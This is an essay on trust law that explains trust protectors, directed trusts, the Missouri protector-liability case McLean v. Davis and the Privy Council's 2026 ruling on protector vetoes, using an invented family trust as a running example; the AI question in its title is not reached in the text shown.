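# Trust protectors and directed trusts: independent oversight of fiduciaries, and whether it suits AI agents

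## What a trust is and how its powers can be divided

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person owns property but must use it for the benefit of someone else. The person who creates the trust, the settlor, transfers money, land, shares or other assets to a trustee, which may be an individual or a company. The trustee holds legal title, so it signs the contracts and deals with banks and buyers as the owner. The settlor can specify what each beneficiary receives. For example, one may receive the income for life and another the capital at age thirty. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides who receives what, and when. The written terms bind the trustee, often for decades after the settlor has died.

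Morley and Sitkoff explain in *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018) that for centuries the law assumed the trustee would hold the power to run a trust. Some settlors now divide that power by naming a protector, a person other than the trustee who can, for instance, dismiss the trustee or block its decisions. Others create a directed trust, in which someone else makes certain decisions, such as which investments to buy, and the trustee carries them out.

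A trustee holds title to property meant for others and may be tempted to misuse it, so trust law makes the trustee a fiduciary, someone who holds power for another's benefit and owes that person legal duties. Loyalty requires the trustee to act only in the beneficiaries' interests. Courts apply this duty strictly, and paying a fair price is usually no defense for a trustee who buys trust property for itself. Prudence requires the care, skill and caution that a sensible investor would use in managing this particular trust. Impartiality matters when beneficiaries want different things, as when a widow who lives on the income wants high-yielding bonds and her children want shares that grow. In Michigan, according to Greenleaf Trust's *Trustees Duty to Delegate* (2023), a trustee must also make a reasonable effort to check the facts behind an investment and must keep costs reasonable. A trustee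 who breaches these duties may have to repay the loss with its own money, even after leaving office.

### Why a trustee needs watching

Duties protect beneficiaries only if somebody notices a breach and acts on it. In an invented example, Helen Marsh puts a controlling stake in the family boatyard and a portfolio of shares and bonds into a trust, with the Calder Trust Company as trustee. The beneficiaries are her son Daniel, her nine-year-old granddaughter Clara and any grandchildren born later. Helen dies four years later, and Calder grows careless. It leaves cash idle and the fees stay high, though nobody steals anything. Clara is still a child, the later grandchildren have not been born, and Daniel only half understands the yearly statement he gets. If he sues, the court may let both sides take their legal costs from the trust fund, so he and his relatives would bear them.

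Daniel cannot easily leave the trust, either. A shareholder who dislikes a company's managers can sell the shares, but settlors often forbid beneficiaries to sell their interests, and few buyers would want an interest that depends on a trustee's discretion. Daniel also cannot count on a court to replace Calder. Under the traditional rule, as Sitkoff (2004) explains in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, courts remove trustees for dishonesty or a serious breach, but not necessarily for lesser breaches or simple disagreement, and they are more reluctant to remove a trustee whom the settlor chose. That rule suits a paid company with wide discretion over a portfolio less well than it suited the amateurs who once held a family's land and had little to decide. Newer American codes have made removal somewhat easier.

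Helen could have done little even if she had lived. Under the traditional rule, a settlor who has handed over the property has no standing to sue the trustee, and one who keeps an interest in the trust to have standing is likely to face extra tax. Sitkoff points out that beneficiaries of a family trust have more reason to sue than small shareholders in a public company, because there are few of them and each has a large stake. The trustee's strict duty of loyalty also partly makes up for beneficiaries' failure to monitor. Oversight is weakest in trusts like Helen's, where most beneficiaries are too young to complain or not yet born.

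Sitkoff analyses all this in terms of agency costs, the economists' term for what people lose when they rely on someone whose interests differ from theirs and whom they cannot fully observe. A company has one such relationship at its centre, between shareholders and managers, but a trust has two. The trustee may neglect the beneficiaries, as Calder does, or the settlor's wishes, and pleasing one side can mean failing the other. For example, if the beneficiaries were all competent adults, they could offer to pay the trustee to hand over the capital at once, which would benefit them and the trustee but defeat the settlor's plan. Sitkoff argues that the law should reduce the agency costs between trustee and beneficiaries only as far as the settlor's original instructions allow. American courts have broadly followed that priority. English law leans towards the beneficiaries, who can together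 end the trust if they are all identifiable adults, whatever the settlor wanted.

In *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, Tritt objects that the theory assumes a conflict of interest and pushes trust law towards maximising wealth, even though a settlor may have more specific aims. The objection about wealth has limited force against a theory that puts the settlor's instructions first. The objection about conflict is stronger, since a sister who serves as trustee unpaid, out of affection, may need very little watching. But protectors first became common where the trustee was a professional company that hardly knew the family, and it is reasonable to assume a conflict of interest there.

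### Four powers that can go to someone else

Helen could have guarded against much of this when she wrote the trust's terms. Suppose she gives some powers to Ines, an old friend and retired schoolteacher, and others to her brother Tom, who has run the boatyard for twenty years.

Ines gets the power to replace Calder with another independent trust company. If a larger bank takes Calder over and the family meets its third account manager in two years, a court would probably not find a serious breach of trust. Ines can still remove Calder by writing a letter, and Calder then has to hand over the assets. Sitkoff reports that settlors who let the beneficiaries replace the trustee also commonly require the new trustee to be independent, partly because a trustee whom the beneficiaries could swap for a friend might become their agent in law.

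She also gets a veto over large payments, so Calder may not pay more than $200,000 of capital to anyone without her written consent. When Calder proposes to give Daniel $900,000 to open a restaurant, she refuses, and the money stays in the trust. She cannot order Calder to spend it on Clara instead. The Privy Council, the highest court for Bermuda, considered in *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)* (2026) whether someone with such a veto may refuse a payment because it is a bad idea, or only because it would be unlawful.

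Tom has the power to direct Calder how to vote the boatyard shares and whether to sell them. When a rival offers to buy the yard, Tom instructs Calder in writing to decline, and Calder, still the registered owner, declines. Without that instruction, Calder might well have sold. Huber, in *Trust Protectors*, notes that professional trustees worry about the risk they run when most of a trust's value is in one asset, and that they may lack the skill to manage a family business or an art collection.

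The last and broadest power, to amend the terms, goes to Ines. Helen's terms divide the capital equally when Clara turns thirty. At twenty-two, Clara has an accident that leaves her in need of lifelong care, while Daniel's business thrives. Ines rewrites the clause so that Clara's share is larger and stays in trust. Sitkoff uses a similar case to show what most settlors would have wanted had they foreseen such events. Without Ines, the family would have to ask a court to change the terms. Her power is limited even if its wording sets no limits. In Huber's example, a protector who can change the beneficiaries cannot replace the settlor's family with the protector's own.

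An amendment of this kind requires no action by Calder. The drafters' comments in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019) distinguish powers to direct the trustee from powers to act independently, and give amendment as an example of the second. Settlors also grant many smaller powers. Morley and Sitkoff's list includes powers to set the trustee's pay, decide whether a settlor has lost mental capacity, move the trust under another state's law, and release a trustee from liability for past acts.

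Helen can choose Ines for her loyalty and judgment, even though Ines could not run a portfolio, and leave Calder to manage the investments. Ines can go on serving after Helen's death and, if the terms allow it, pick her own successor, though each successor is likely to have known Helen less well. But the family must now rely on Ines too, and she may lose interest or grow fond of Daniel. Sitkoff judged that the benefits would probably outweigh these new drawbacks, but he based this on reasoning, not measurement. Another legal scholar, Sterk, pressed two questions that this leaves open: whether a protector owes anyone duties that a court will enforce, and how the protector's powers affect the trustee's own responsibilities. If nobody can hold Ines to account, Helen now has the same problem with her.

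### Two separate origins

According to the Privy Council, protectors became common in offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s. Offshore jurisdictions typically require a local trustee, often a professional company with no personal knowledge of the settlor's family. Settlors wanted someone to watch that company, or simply to carry messages between it and the family. Huber describes American settlors who moved assets abroad to protect them and then had to give control to an unknown trustee in an unfamiliar country. Many named a friend or a lawyer as protector, with power to replace the trustee or move the trust elsewhere. In 2004 Sitkoff wrote that protectors had spread to ordinary trusts. Briggs writes in *Protectors and powers of consent in offshore trusts* that they remain rare in trusts based in the United Kingdom.

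Directed trusts are older, and they began in Delaware with less suspicion of the trustee. *Directed Trusts* (Nenno, 2020) traces them through two court cases. The US Supreme Court decided one in 1958, concerning a 1935 trust that already had advisers. In the other, a settlor named Elbridge Stuart had set up a system of advisers in a February 1942 amendment. The Delaware legislature wrote the practice into statute in 1986. Nenno is a lawyer at Wilmington Trust, a Delaware company that sells these services, so he has a commercial reason to stress the state's long experience. Both cases, however, are on the public record.

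His examples of clients who want this arrangement include a founder who puts shares of the family company into a trust but wants to go on deciding when to sell them, and a family that wants to keep the money manager it has used for years. Such clients are content to have a corporate trustee handle the administration, and they expect it to charge less because it makes fewer decisions.

### Protector, adviser, trust director

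These two lines of practice have since merged, and their terms are used inconsistently. Huber reports one working distinction, in which an adviser exercises powers that trustees ordinarily have, such as choosing investments, and a protector holds powers they ordinarily lack, such as changing the beneficiaries. By that distinction, Tom is an adviser and Ines, who has the power to amend, is a protector.

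State legislatures have not kept to it. As Morley and Sitkoff show, Delaware's statute counts a protector as one kind of adviser. South Dakota's has separate investment and distribution advisers, each with a ready-made set of powers, and circularly defines a protector as anyone the trust document appoints as protector. Nevada has four categories. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model law for states to adopt, uses a single term, "trust director", for a non-trustee who holds a "power of direction", whatever the document calls that person. The Utah Legislature's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2025) is a recent enactment of it.

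A power of direction in this sense is broader than the everyday phrase suggests. It includes Ines's veto and her power to amend, as well as Tom's instructions about the boatyard. It does not include the power to remove a trustee, so a friend who held only that power would ordinarily be called a protector but would not be a trust director under the act.

### Direction, delegation and co-trusteeship

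Tom's role can look like that of a hired expert, but the law treats the two very differently. If Calder, on its own initiative, engaged an investment firm to run the portfolio, it would be delegating. The Illinois General Assembly's *Delegation by trustee* sets a duty not to delegate decisions that call for judgment, except those a prudent trustee could properly delegate. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation by trustee*, the trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the terms of the job, and periodically reviewing the agent's performance. Under the New Mexico provision in Pocket Law's *Delegation by trustee*, the trustee is protected from liability for the agent's actions only if it has met these requirements.

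Helen chose Tom, and Calder cannot dismiss him or change his job. Calder must normally follow his instructions even when it would have decided otherwise, within limits that vary from state to state. Holding Calder responsible for Tom's judgment as if it had hired him would give it the risk without the control, so the uniform act places the main responsibility on the director. Ines's veto leaves more responsibility with Calder, which still forms its own view and makes the proposal, while Ines can only agree or refuse. Nenno therefore calls a trust that works this way a "consent trust" and distinguishes it from a directed trust.

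Helen could instead have made Tom a trustee alongside Calder. Co-trustees are traditionally a safeguard against each other. Each must take part in running the trust and use reasonable care to stop the other from committing a serious breach. A Scottish judge acknowledged in 1897 that it is "disagreeable to take a cotrustee by the throat" but held that trustees must do disagreeable things when the estate requires it. A majority can now usually decide when there are more than two trustees, but Tom and Calder would both have to agree.

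Some states now let a settlor relax these rules, so that one co-trustee can follow another's decisions with little more responsibility than a directed trustee has. The two arrangements still differ in who holds title. Tom, as a director, owns none of the boatyard shares, and a buyer takes title from Calder. If Tom were a co-trustee, he would own the shares jointly with Calder, who could not transfer them alone.

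## Whether a protector owes duties: McLean v. Davis in Missouri

Helen's terms allow Ines to replace the Calder Trust Company at any time but don't specify when she must. If Ines ignores the yearly statements while Calder depletes the portfolio, Clara may want to sue her as well as Calder. Missouri's courts spent nine years on a claim of this kind, *McLean v. Davis*, in which a protector had the power to remove the trustees but didn't use it.

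### The trust and the lawsuit

A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic. His first lawyer, Patrick Davis, referred him to another, J. Michael Ponder, who won him a large settlement. In March 1999 Robert's grandmother set up a special needs trust to hold the money. Such a trust supplements government benefits and is designed to keep the beneficiary eligible for them. She named Merrill Lynch Trust Company and David Potashnick as trustees, and Ponder as protector.

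Marshall (2013) explains in *Trusts & Estates Law* that settlors appoint protectors as a check on the trustees of special needs trusts like this one, because an ill or disabled beneficiary may need someone to take a personal interest in how the trustee behaves.

Both trustees resigned in May 1999, and Ponder replaced them with Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. According to Chief Judge Francis (2013), in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. J. Michael Ponder*, the new trustees had referred clients to Ponder over the years, and Ponder had shared part of the resulting fees with Davis and his firm. Robert and his attorney allegedly told Ponder in the summer of 2000 that the trustees were misspending the money. Ponder denied this. Ponder picked successors for himself and Davis, and the two resigned in July 2001.

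Robert's mother, Linda, became a trustee a year later, and in August 2004 she sued the former trustees and protectors. Her lawyers calculated that the trust had held at least $1,022,051 in August 1999 and roughly $180,000 in 2002. In 2005 the trial court threw out the claim against Ponder, ruling that he had no legal duty to supervise the trustees. The other defendants later settled.

### What the first appeal left open

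The claim depended on section 5.4 of the trust's terms, which let Ponder remove any trustee, appoint a replacement, and name his own successor. It gave him no power to tell the trustees what to do. His authority was "conferred in a fiduciary capacity", but he would "not be liable for any action taken in good faith".

The Missouri Court of Appeals revived the claim in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Patrick Davis, P.C.* (2009). Judge Don Burrell wrote that no reported Missouri case had dealt with a protector's duties. He found that the legislature had not imposed any, so they could come only from the relationship between the parties or from the trust's wording. Anyone who acts as a fiduciary owes at least loyalty and confidentiality. Burrell also reasoned that the immunity for good-faith actions implied some duty of care, since Ponder would otherwise have had little need for immunity,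 and that the immunity would not cover bad faith.

Burrell suggested that the grandmother might have expected Ponder to supervise the trustees, because section 5.4 let him stop a trustee he had removed from choosing its own successor. But he added in a footnote that the court was not holding that this wording created a duty to supervise. He also left open whether Ponder owed his duties to Robert or to the trust itself.

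Ponder also argued that he could not have caused any loss, because Robert could have asked a court to remove the trustees. Burrell rejected this because Ponder had given no facts about how or when Robert could have done so. If the argument had succeeded, few protectors would be liable for failing to remove a trustee, since a beneficiary can usually go to court.

The other two judges reluctantly agreed with the result. Judge Rahmeyer refused to equate a right to remove trustees with a duty to remove them. She added that a protector who hears about misspending has not necessarily acted in bad faith. Judge Parrish pointed out that section 5.4 mentions the protector's authority but never duties, and thought Ponder could be liable only for bad faith. He called trusts "dangerous devices" when they create roles that the law has not yet defined. The decision is therefore a narrow precedent. It let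 a claim go forward against a protector whom the terms called a fiduciary, but two of the three judges doubted that he had a duty to supervise.

### Why the claim failed

The trial judge ruled on Ponder's duties in October 2011, six days before the jury trial. He held that Ponder had no obligation to monitor the trustees but could not ignore conduct that threatened the trust's purposes. If Ponder knew of such conduct, he might have had a duty to remove a trustee.

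After three days of evidence from Linda's side, the judge directed a verdict for Ponder, so the jury never decided the case. A claim for breach of fiduciary duty requires proof of a duty, a breach, causation and harm, and Linda's lawyers had not proved that Ponder's inaction cost the trust anything. Their expert, Hardy Menees, testified that Ponder should have removed Davis in December 1999, partly because the trustees had spent 22% of the capital in the last quarter of that year. But Menees acknowledged that they had spent it before anyone asked Ponder to remove them. Nobody testified that a new trustee could have recovered the money, or explained what one would have done differently from then on.

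On appeal, the lawyers listed purchases they considered wasteful, including nearly $148,000 of electronics and a $50,000 fence that they said should have cost $18,000 at most. Francis found that the trustees had spent more than two-thirds of the electronics money by the end of 1999. The lawyers had not shown which later purchases a replacement trustee would have refused. The trial judge had agreed that the affair was a "disaster", but the financial records showed only that the money was gone. Robert would have had large expenses under any trustee.

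The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in 2013 and treated the arguments about breach and bad faith as moot. It did not decide whether Ponder had to act on the alleged warnings. The trial judge's ruling comes closest to answering that question, but it does not bind other courts.

Linda's claim might have been stronger if she had based it on Ponder's appointment of Davis in May 1999. Choosing a trustee is a use of the protector's power, so she would not have needed to prove a duty to monitor. The heavy spending also came after the appointment. She would still have had to overcome the good-faith clause, and possibly a time limit, since she sued more than five years after the appointment.

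Burrell's open question, whether a protector's duty runs to the beneficiary or to the trust, can affect which harms a court will compensate. Witnesses were ready to testify that the trustees had kept Robert out of his own house, but the judge told the jury to disregard that evidence. The trust was the only plaintiff left, and a trust cannot suffer distress. Robert's personal claims were no longer in the case because only the trust had appealed in 2007.

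### Holding a power and having to use it

The lawsuit combined three separate questions: whether Ponder was a fiduciary, whether he had to watch the trustees, and what the good-faith clause excused. The trust's wording made him a fiduciary, so he could not use his powers for his own benefit, for example by selling the post of trustee. But being a fiduciary does not by itself determine how much work he had to do. A trustee has property to look after every day, whereas a protector who can only hire and fire trustees may have no reason to act for years.

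The judges' views on monitoring would lead to different results for Ines. A full duty to monitor would require her to read Calder's statements and make her responsible for what a careful reader would have noticed. Under the trial judge's rule, she would not have to read them, but she might have to act once Daniel sent her proof of waste. On Parrish's view, with a clause like section 5.4, she would be liable only for bad faith.

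The trial judge's rule is fair to a protector who, like Ponder under section 5.4, has no right to see the accounts. But it gives protectors a reason not to find out what the trustees are doing. It also limits a protector's responsibility to losses that occur after a warning. If Ponder had been obliged to monitor the trustees from May 1999, the spending in the last quarter of that year would have been open to dispute.

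The good-faith clause protected Ponder from liability for honest mistakes, probably including careless ones. A clause like this would protect Ines if she read Daniel's letter, misjudged it and left Calder in place, but not if she ignored the letter because Calder employed her nephew. To overcome the clause, Linda therefore needed evidence of Ponder's motives. The referral fees suggested a motive but did not prove that he had acted on it. The clause covered "any action taken", while the complaint was that he had taken none. Parrish treated actions and inactions alike, and the court never resolved whether the clause covered inaction.

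### What states presume

If a trust's terms do not say whether a protector is a fiduciary, state law determines whether the protector is one. In 2006, Missouri's code presumed that anyone other than a beneficiary who held a "power to direct" was a fiduciary, bound to act in good faith and liable for losses from a breach. Burrell quoted this rule in a footnote but did not rely on it. A power to dismiss a trustee is not obviously a power to direct one, and the code did not then mention protectors by name.

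The legislature soon filled that gap. *Section 456.8-808 Powers to direct* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2013) defines a trust protector as anyone, other than the settlor, a trustee or a beneficiary, to whom the trust's terms expressly grant one or more powers over the trust. The version that took effect in August 2018, *Section 456.8-808* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2021), allows the terms to give a protector any powers they expressly state. A Missouri court would no longer have to treat the role as unknown to the legislature, as Burrell did.

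Delaware lets the settlor decide whether a trust director owes fiduciary duties. Greenleaf Trust's *Whats Happened to Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that, according to a panel, a director there need not be a fiduciary, but the duty then stays with the directed trustee. If that is right, a settlor who frees the director from duties leaves the trustee with more responsibility. Some legislatures outside the United States go further and treat protectors as non-fiduciaries, or let the trust's terms declare them so.

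Alexander Bove, whom the trial judge in *McLean* barred from testifying about Ponder's duties, opposes this trend. In *Trust Protectors: A Practice Manual with Forms*, he argues that a protector is a fiduciary, with limited exceptions. The Uniform Directed Trust Act takes a position close to Bove's. By default, trust directors owe the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. But the act excludes powers to appoint or remove trustees, so even this default would not have covered Ponder.

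Ferges, Dibble and colleagues (2023) warn in *Who's the Boss?* that differences between state laws make it uncertain who is liable, and ask whether a settlor could arrange a trust so that neither the trustee nor the director is accountable. Requiring the trustee to monitor the protector would be one safeguard, but South Dakota's statute (LegalFix, *Section 55-1B-2*) makes that harder to enforce, because a trustee does not take on a duty to monitor by carrying out administrative tasks connected with the protector's decisions.

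### Whether duties are worth their cost

The title of Gregory Alexander's 2006 article, *Trust Protectors: Who Will Watch the Watchmen?*, states the basic worry, and the facts of *McLean* fit it closely. Ponder had chosen the trustees himself and had a financial tie to them. Robert was badly placed to monitor Ponder or the trustees, and in 2001 a court found him legally incompetent. Linda sued only after she became a trustee.

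The usual remedy is to give the protector duties that a court will enforce, but this did little for Robert. Ponder was a fiduciary throughout his time as protector, yet the lawsuit recovered nothing from him. Somebody still has to notice the breach and sue, as with a trustee's duties, and Linda's lawyers then failed to trace the loss. Parrish wrote in 2009 that trusts operate with limited supervision and that time and expense can make going to court impractical.

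Duties also have drawbacks. In the same issue of the *Cardozo Law Review* as Alexander, Sterk analysed protectors in terms of the agency costs they avoid and the new ones they create. A heavy duty to monitor could make protectors less neglectful, but also more expensive and more cautious. If beneficiaries can sue a protector for failing to notice waste, the protector will want regular accounts, insurance and a fee. A friend like Ines may turn the job down, or she may accept it and then dismiss a competent trustee at the first complaint to protect herself.

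This objection is weak on the facts of *McLean*. By Linda's figures, the trust shrank by more than $800,000 in about three years. Much of that may have gone to legitimate expenses, but reading the accounts would have cost far less than $800,000. The danger for Robert was a protector who did too little. The objection is stronger for a small trust with an unpaid protector and competent adult beneficiaries. It is also stronger for a power to amend, because fear of a lawsuit might stop Ines from changing the terms to help Clara after her accident. Sterk suggested that the right duties may depend on why the settlor appointed the protector and which powers the protector holds, and these examples support that view.

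In *Regularizing the Trust Protector*, Miller also doubts that the law should make every protector a fiduciary, and proposes a structured test based on the facts of each appointment. Rahmeyer would probably have welcomed such facts, since she complained that nothing in the record explained why the law firm that drafted the trust had included a protector. The drawback of such a test is that protectors may not know in advance whether they are fiduciaries. Ponder took office in 1999, and the trial judge did not define his duties until ten years after he had resigned.

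Helen can spare Ines that uncertainty by writing the duty into the trust. The terms could require Calder to send Ines a statement every quarter and require Ines to read it. They could also excuse Ines's honest misjudgments but not a failure to read the statements. If Calder wasted money and Ines did nothing, Clara's lawyers could count the losses from the first statement that showed the waste.

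## How a veto should be used: the Privy Council's 2026 ruling on protectors

Linda McLean sued a protector for not using a power. A veto raises a different problem, because the protector has to answer whenever the trustee asks for consent. Suppose the Calder Trust Company proposes a payment that Helen's terms allow and that a sensible trustee could make, but Ines thinks it unwise. Trust documents seldom specify whether a protector may refuse consent for that reason. The Privy Council considered this question in *A v C* (the X Trusts case), and on 19 March 2026 its five judges unanimously reversed two Bermuda courts.

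### The plan to divide the X Trusts

Mr X, a businessman, and his relatives began setting up trusts in the 1950s. The main beneficiaries are now his son's family, which the courts call the A branch, and his daughter's family, the B branch. The trusts own a large block of shares in OpCo, the courts' name for the company he founded.

Bermudian trust companies replaced many of the English trustees in 1989 and 1990. *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (Gloster, 2023) describes the new trustees as far away from the family and hardly known to it. In 1994 and 1995, under a scheme called Operation Protector, the trustees added nearly identical protector clauses to 55 of the trusts. Another 18 had similar clauses from the start. The trustees need the protectors' prior written consent to pay capital to a beneficiary or to sell, pledge or vote the OpCo shares. The protectors are two Jersey companies, and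 the clauses state no grounds for refusing consent.

In 2017 the trustees proposed to divide the whole property, worth billions of pounds, between the two branches. Their starting point was two thirds for the A branch and one third for the B branch. The protectors had three objections. They could not tell whether the trustees meant the division to be revocable. They thought the OpCo shares might lose value unless the new owners agreed to vote together and to offer shares to each other before selling to outsiders. They also thought the split was unfair.

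Trustees in these jurisdictions can ask a court to approve a momentous decision in advance, which lawyers call a blessing. The court considers whether a reasonable and properly informed trustee could make the decision, not whether it is the best one. The Supreme Court of Bermuda blessed the preliminary plan in October 2020, but the trustees still needed the protectors' consent. In January 2021 they asked the court what the protectors were entitled to consider.

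Under the narrow role, a protector applies the same test as a court giving its blessing and must consent if the proposal passes. The protector can block a plan that is illegal, that no reasonable trustee would adopt, or that the trustees reached without considering something important. Under the wider role, the protector forms its own view of the merits and may refuse a proposal that passes the test. The A branch, which liked the plan, argued for the narrow role, and the B branch argued for the wider one.

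### Why two Bermuda courts chose the narrow role

In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021), Judge Kawaley accepted that the consent clauses, read literally, created a veto, but he chose the narrow role because of the surrounding provisions. The trustees held the powers to pay out capital and deal in the shares, and the protectors could only restrict the use of those powers. The protectors could waive the need for their consent, and if two of them disagreed, the trustees could go ahead. Most of the deeds indemnified the trustees but not the protectors, and Kawaley doubted that professionals would take on so much decision-making without an indemnity. Most of the textbooks he consulted described a protector as a watchdog.

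Kawaley thought this still left the protectors able to test the trustees' ideas, suggest alternatives and pass on what they knew about the family. The trustees would have reason to listen, since they might have to go to court if the protectors refused consent.

The Court of Appeal agreed with the result. Gloster argued that the wider role would make the protectors the real decision-makers. In one of her examples, the trustees want to pay a beneficiary, M. The protectors think N should receive something too, and the trustees disagree. Both views are reasonable, but if the protectors refuse consent, neither M nor N gets anything. In another example, the trustees agree to pay a young woman's university fees. The protectors refuse because she has behaved irresponsibly in the past and the settlor had insisted that university would be wasted on her. Gloster found it very surprising that they could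 do this when the trustees had already weighed both points.

She also expected the wider role to waste time and money. The trustees would take advice, consult the family and decide, and then the protectors would do the same, perhaps just before a shareholders' vote. The narrow role gives both sides one test. If they disagree, a court can apply it, and the protectors must consent to a proposal that passes.

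### A different question

The Privy Council declined to choose between the two roles as the parties had presented them, because nothing showed that the settlor had either in mind. It asked instead what constraints the trust documents placed on the protectors. Someone whose consent is required can normally refuse it freely. For example, a landlord whose tenant needs permission to keep a pet need not be reasonable unless the lease or a statute requires it. A settlor may deliberately leave out such limits, trusting the chosen person's good sense more than a set of rules.

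This change of question largely decided the case. The A branch had argued that the consent clauses, unlike others in the deeds, did not mention a "discretion", but it now had to find words that took the discretion away. The underlying disagreement was about whether a protector's office has a standard content, as a trustee's does. Gloster thought courts could develop general principles from the standard clauses that drafters use. The Privy Council held that the word "protector" has no settled legal meaning and that people with the title hold very different powers. The contrast between Ponder, who could only hire and fire, and Ines, who can rewrite the terms, supports the Privy Council on this point.

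Protectors still have less freedom than landlords. Everyone agreed that the protectors of the X Trusts were fiduciaries, so they owed three duties under the general law. They may not profit from their position or act where their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. Under the proper purpose rule, which the Privy Council had also considered in *Grand View v Wong* (2022), they may use the veto only for the purposes for which they received it. For example, Ines could not block a payment to pressure Calder into changing its accountant, because Calder does not need her consent to change accountants.

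A protector owes loyalty to the beneficiaries, even when the settlor would have wanted something else. In a 2012 Jersey case discussed by the Privy Council, a protector saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer" of the settlors' wishes. The court held that his duty was at most to see that the trustees gave those wishes due regard. This partly answers Gloster's university example. Protectors would breach their duty if they refused the fees simply to carry out the settlor's views. But the wider role would let them refuse if they judged from the young woman's record that the payment would be bad for her.

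The A branch also argued that the protectors' fiduciary status implied the narrow role. It said that beneficiaries are entitled only to lawful conduct by the trustees, so a protector of their rights can check only whether the trustees acted lawfully. It added that trustees may favor one beneficiary over another, whereas protectors owe their duties to all the beneficiaries together and so cannot judge whether a favor is deserved. The Privy Council gave much the same reply to both arguments. The A branch accepted that a settlor could expressly grant the wider role, which would be impossible if either argument were right. A fiduciary's duties depend on the role, so they cannot be used to determine its scope.

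### Evidence from the deeds

The judges then checked their reading against the rest of the deeds. They relied on three provisions, two of which the Bermuda courts had used to support the narrow role.

One provision allows the protectors to waive consent for a single decision or to give up their powers permanently. Gloster took this to suggest that the role was less important than the B branch claimed. The Privy Council found it odd that a settlor would appoint a watchdog to catch unlawful acts and then let it stand down whenever it liked. The A branch suggested that waivers might be useful in an emergency or for repeated transactions, but that does not explain a permanent release.

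The other clause applies when several protectors disagree. The trustees may then proceed after consulting each protector and considering their views. If the protectors' job were to check legality, the trustees could make a payment that one protector believed was unlawful, without even taking legal advice. The clause makes better sense if the protectors are likely to disagree about whether a payment is wise. Gloster replied that trustees have to consider protectors' views anyway. That explains the duty to consult, but not why the trustees could proceed despite a protector's doubt about legality.

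The third argument is based on how few decisions need the protector's consent. The Privy Council reasoned that a settlor worried about unlawful conduct would want a check on many more decisions, or on all of them. This is the weakest of the three, because legal review costs money and a settlor might sensibly reserve it for the largest transactions.

The judges also thought that a settlor who wanted a legality check would have required the protectors to be suitably qualified, for instance as trust lawyers. Gloster had already answered a similar point from a Jersey judge by saying that a protector who knows the family can make sure the trustees consider the right facts, and can hire a lawyer when necessary. But Helen could have used Ines's knowledge without giving her a veto, by requiring Calder to consult her.

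### Deadlock and cost

The A branch warned that the wider role would cause delay and expense. The Privy Council replied that the branch had offered no evidence of how such arrangements work in practice. It added that trustees who keep the protectors informed while developing a plan should not lose much time, and that any extra cost would be small for trusts of this size. The point about cost does not apply to a trust like Helen's, where a second set of advisers could use up a noticeable part of a $250,000 payment.

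Deadlock was the stronger objection, since the trustees and protectors of the X Trusts were already deadlocked. The judges treated the possibility as a deliberate part of the design, because a settlor who requires consent for a major transaction intends that the transaction will sometimes not happen. Both sides have a duty to look for common ground, but the trust can continue as it is if they find none.

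Courts can also sometimes bypass a protector's veto. Counsel for the B branch told the Court of Appeal that English and Bermudian statutes let a court authorize a transaction that is expedient for the trust when the trustees lack the power to carry it out. Bermuda's statute covers distributions to beneficiaries as well as administrative matters. Gloster describes a 2020 Jersey case in which the court dispensed with the protectors' consent to a £50,000 payment because the trustee was concerned about showing them confidential information. These remedies are for unusual cases, and a court that used them routinely would take away the veto the settlor granted.

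The Privy Council decided that the protectors could refuse consent because they thought the two-to-one division was unfair, but it did not decide whether the division was fair.

### Two earlier rulings for the wider role

An English judge had reached a similar result in 2020, in *PTNZ v AS*. The settlor was the original protector of four family trusts. An early variation of the trusts widened the protector's power to give or withhold consent, and the settlor died while the trustee was asking the court to bless two decisions (Wills & Trusts Law Reports, *PTNZ v AS & ors*, 2020). Shuman (2020) held that the new protector could refuse consent even if the trustee was acting reasonably and for proper purposes.

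Shuman's decision carries limited weight. The only lawyer who argued the opposing case represented the neutral trustee and made the argument at the judge's request. Shuman also described the protector's power as held jointly with the trustee. Both Gloster and the Jersey judge who favored the wider role rejected this description. The holder of a joint power helps make the decision, but a protector with a veto only accepts or rejects what the trustee has decided.

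The Jersey case, *Piedmont and Riviera* (2021), is more important because it explains how a protector should behave. It concerned two family trusts with net assets of about $42 million, according to the Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *Re Piedmont Trust and Riviera Trust* (2022). In November 2019 the trustees proposed a distribution that the protector would not accept. They reconsidered, and early in 2021 they proposed a different plan, which the protector accepted. Some beneficiaries complained that the protector had exceeded its role. Sir Michael Birt, the presiding judge, disagreed. He reasoned that a settlor would gain almost nothing by appointing a trusted friend if protectors could ask only what a court would ask. He gave the example of trustees who pay a large sum to a young grandchild at the grandchild's request. Such a payment may be rational but still be exactly what the settlor wanted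 a protector to prevent.

Birt also said that a protector may not take over the decision by announcing that it will consent to only one outcome, though it may explain its concerns and suggest changes. The Piedmont protector had emailed the trustees proposing specific distributions, which Birt accepted because the email was plainly a suggestion. The protector later approved a very different plan. Bedell Cristin's *Jersey Court declines to follow Bermuda Court on the role of protectors* (2021) adds that protectors are entitled to understand the trustee's reasons before they decide.

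Birt said that protectors should often approve a proposal even when they would have chosen a better one. Gloster thought this contradicted the wider role, since a protector with an independent discretion ought to refuse a second-best plan. But Birt's advice is compatible with the wider role, because a protector can judge whether a proposal is good enough to allow without asking whether it is the best available. Refusing every second-best plan would usually leave the beneficiaries with no plan at all.

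Most legal writers sided with Birt. The Privy Council counted six articles from 2021 and 2022, five for the wider role and one for the narrow role. The advocates who had argued each side in Jersey wrote or co-wrote two of the six.

### One payment under each role

Suppose Clara is fifteen and the trust's portfolio is worth $2.4 million. Helen's terms let Calder pay capital to any beneficiary it chooses until Clara turns thirty, when the rest is divided equally. Calder proposes to pay Daniel $1.6 million now, so he can clear his debts and buy a house, and to keep $800,000 for Clara and any later grandchildren. It has checked Daniel's finances, estimated the cost of Clara's education and taken legal advice, and a court would bless the decision.

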